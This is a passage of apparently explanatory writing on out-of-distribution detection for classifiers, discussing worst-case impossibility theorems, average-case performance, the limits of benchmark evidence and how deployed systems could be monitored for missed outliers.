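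These results show how much a sample of the real outliers can help, even without labels, but not how well the detector works on a new kind of outlier. Collecting the sample also takes time, so the method can't protect against the first outliers of each kind.

### Are real outliers kinder than the worst case?

The impossibility theorems concern the worst pair of distributions in a large set. In practice, perhaps only an attacker would place outliers in a gap one millionth wide. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have properties that make detection easier, and because the detectors face average cases. They propose studying the average error over possible out-distributions instead of the worst error.

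Empirical methods can reasonably be defended because a particular detector may work despite impossibility theorems about learning. These theorems show that its success depends on facts about the outliers that the training data can't establish, but those facts may well be favourable. In the early outlier exposure experiments, training a house-number classifier with web photographs as example outliers made it better at detecting emojis, though no theorem guaranteed this.

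An average over out-distributions depends on how likely each one is, so a theorem about the average case would have to assume those probabilities. Someone would then have to check them against the outliers that systems receive in practice.

Current benchmarks are weak evidence that a detector will catch unknown outliers, because researchers chose the test datasets, often for convenience. The number of datasets also matters more than the number of pictures. Suppose a detector does well on all of eight kinds of outlier, with thousands of pictures of each. If the eight kinds were a random sample of the kinds it will meet, the calculation from the start of this section would apply to kinds instead of pictures. With 95% confidence, the detector would fail on at most 31% of kinds. To lower this limit to 5%, it would have to do well on all of 59 randomly chosen kinds.

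Detection can fail on ordinary outliers as well as in unlikely worst cases. Meinke and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, trained with OpenImages as the auxiliary set, missed about half of the unaltered CIFAR-100 pictures. A system that mostly encounters outliers like these will also perform poorly on average.

Better evidence would come from records of systems in use. Developers would keep the detector and its threshold unchanged, collect inputs over a long period, and have people label a random sample. They would report the miss rate separately for each kind of outlier, especially for kinds that first appeared after training. Similar results across many sites and years would support the claim that real outliers are mostly benign in that application.

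The sample must include inputs that the detector accepted, because the missed outliers are among them. If one input in a thousand is an outlier and the detector catches 90% of outliers, only about one accepted input in 10,000 is a missed outlier. People would have to check roughly a million accepted inputs to find a hundred missed outliers.
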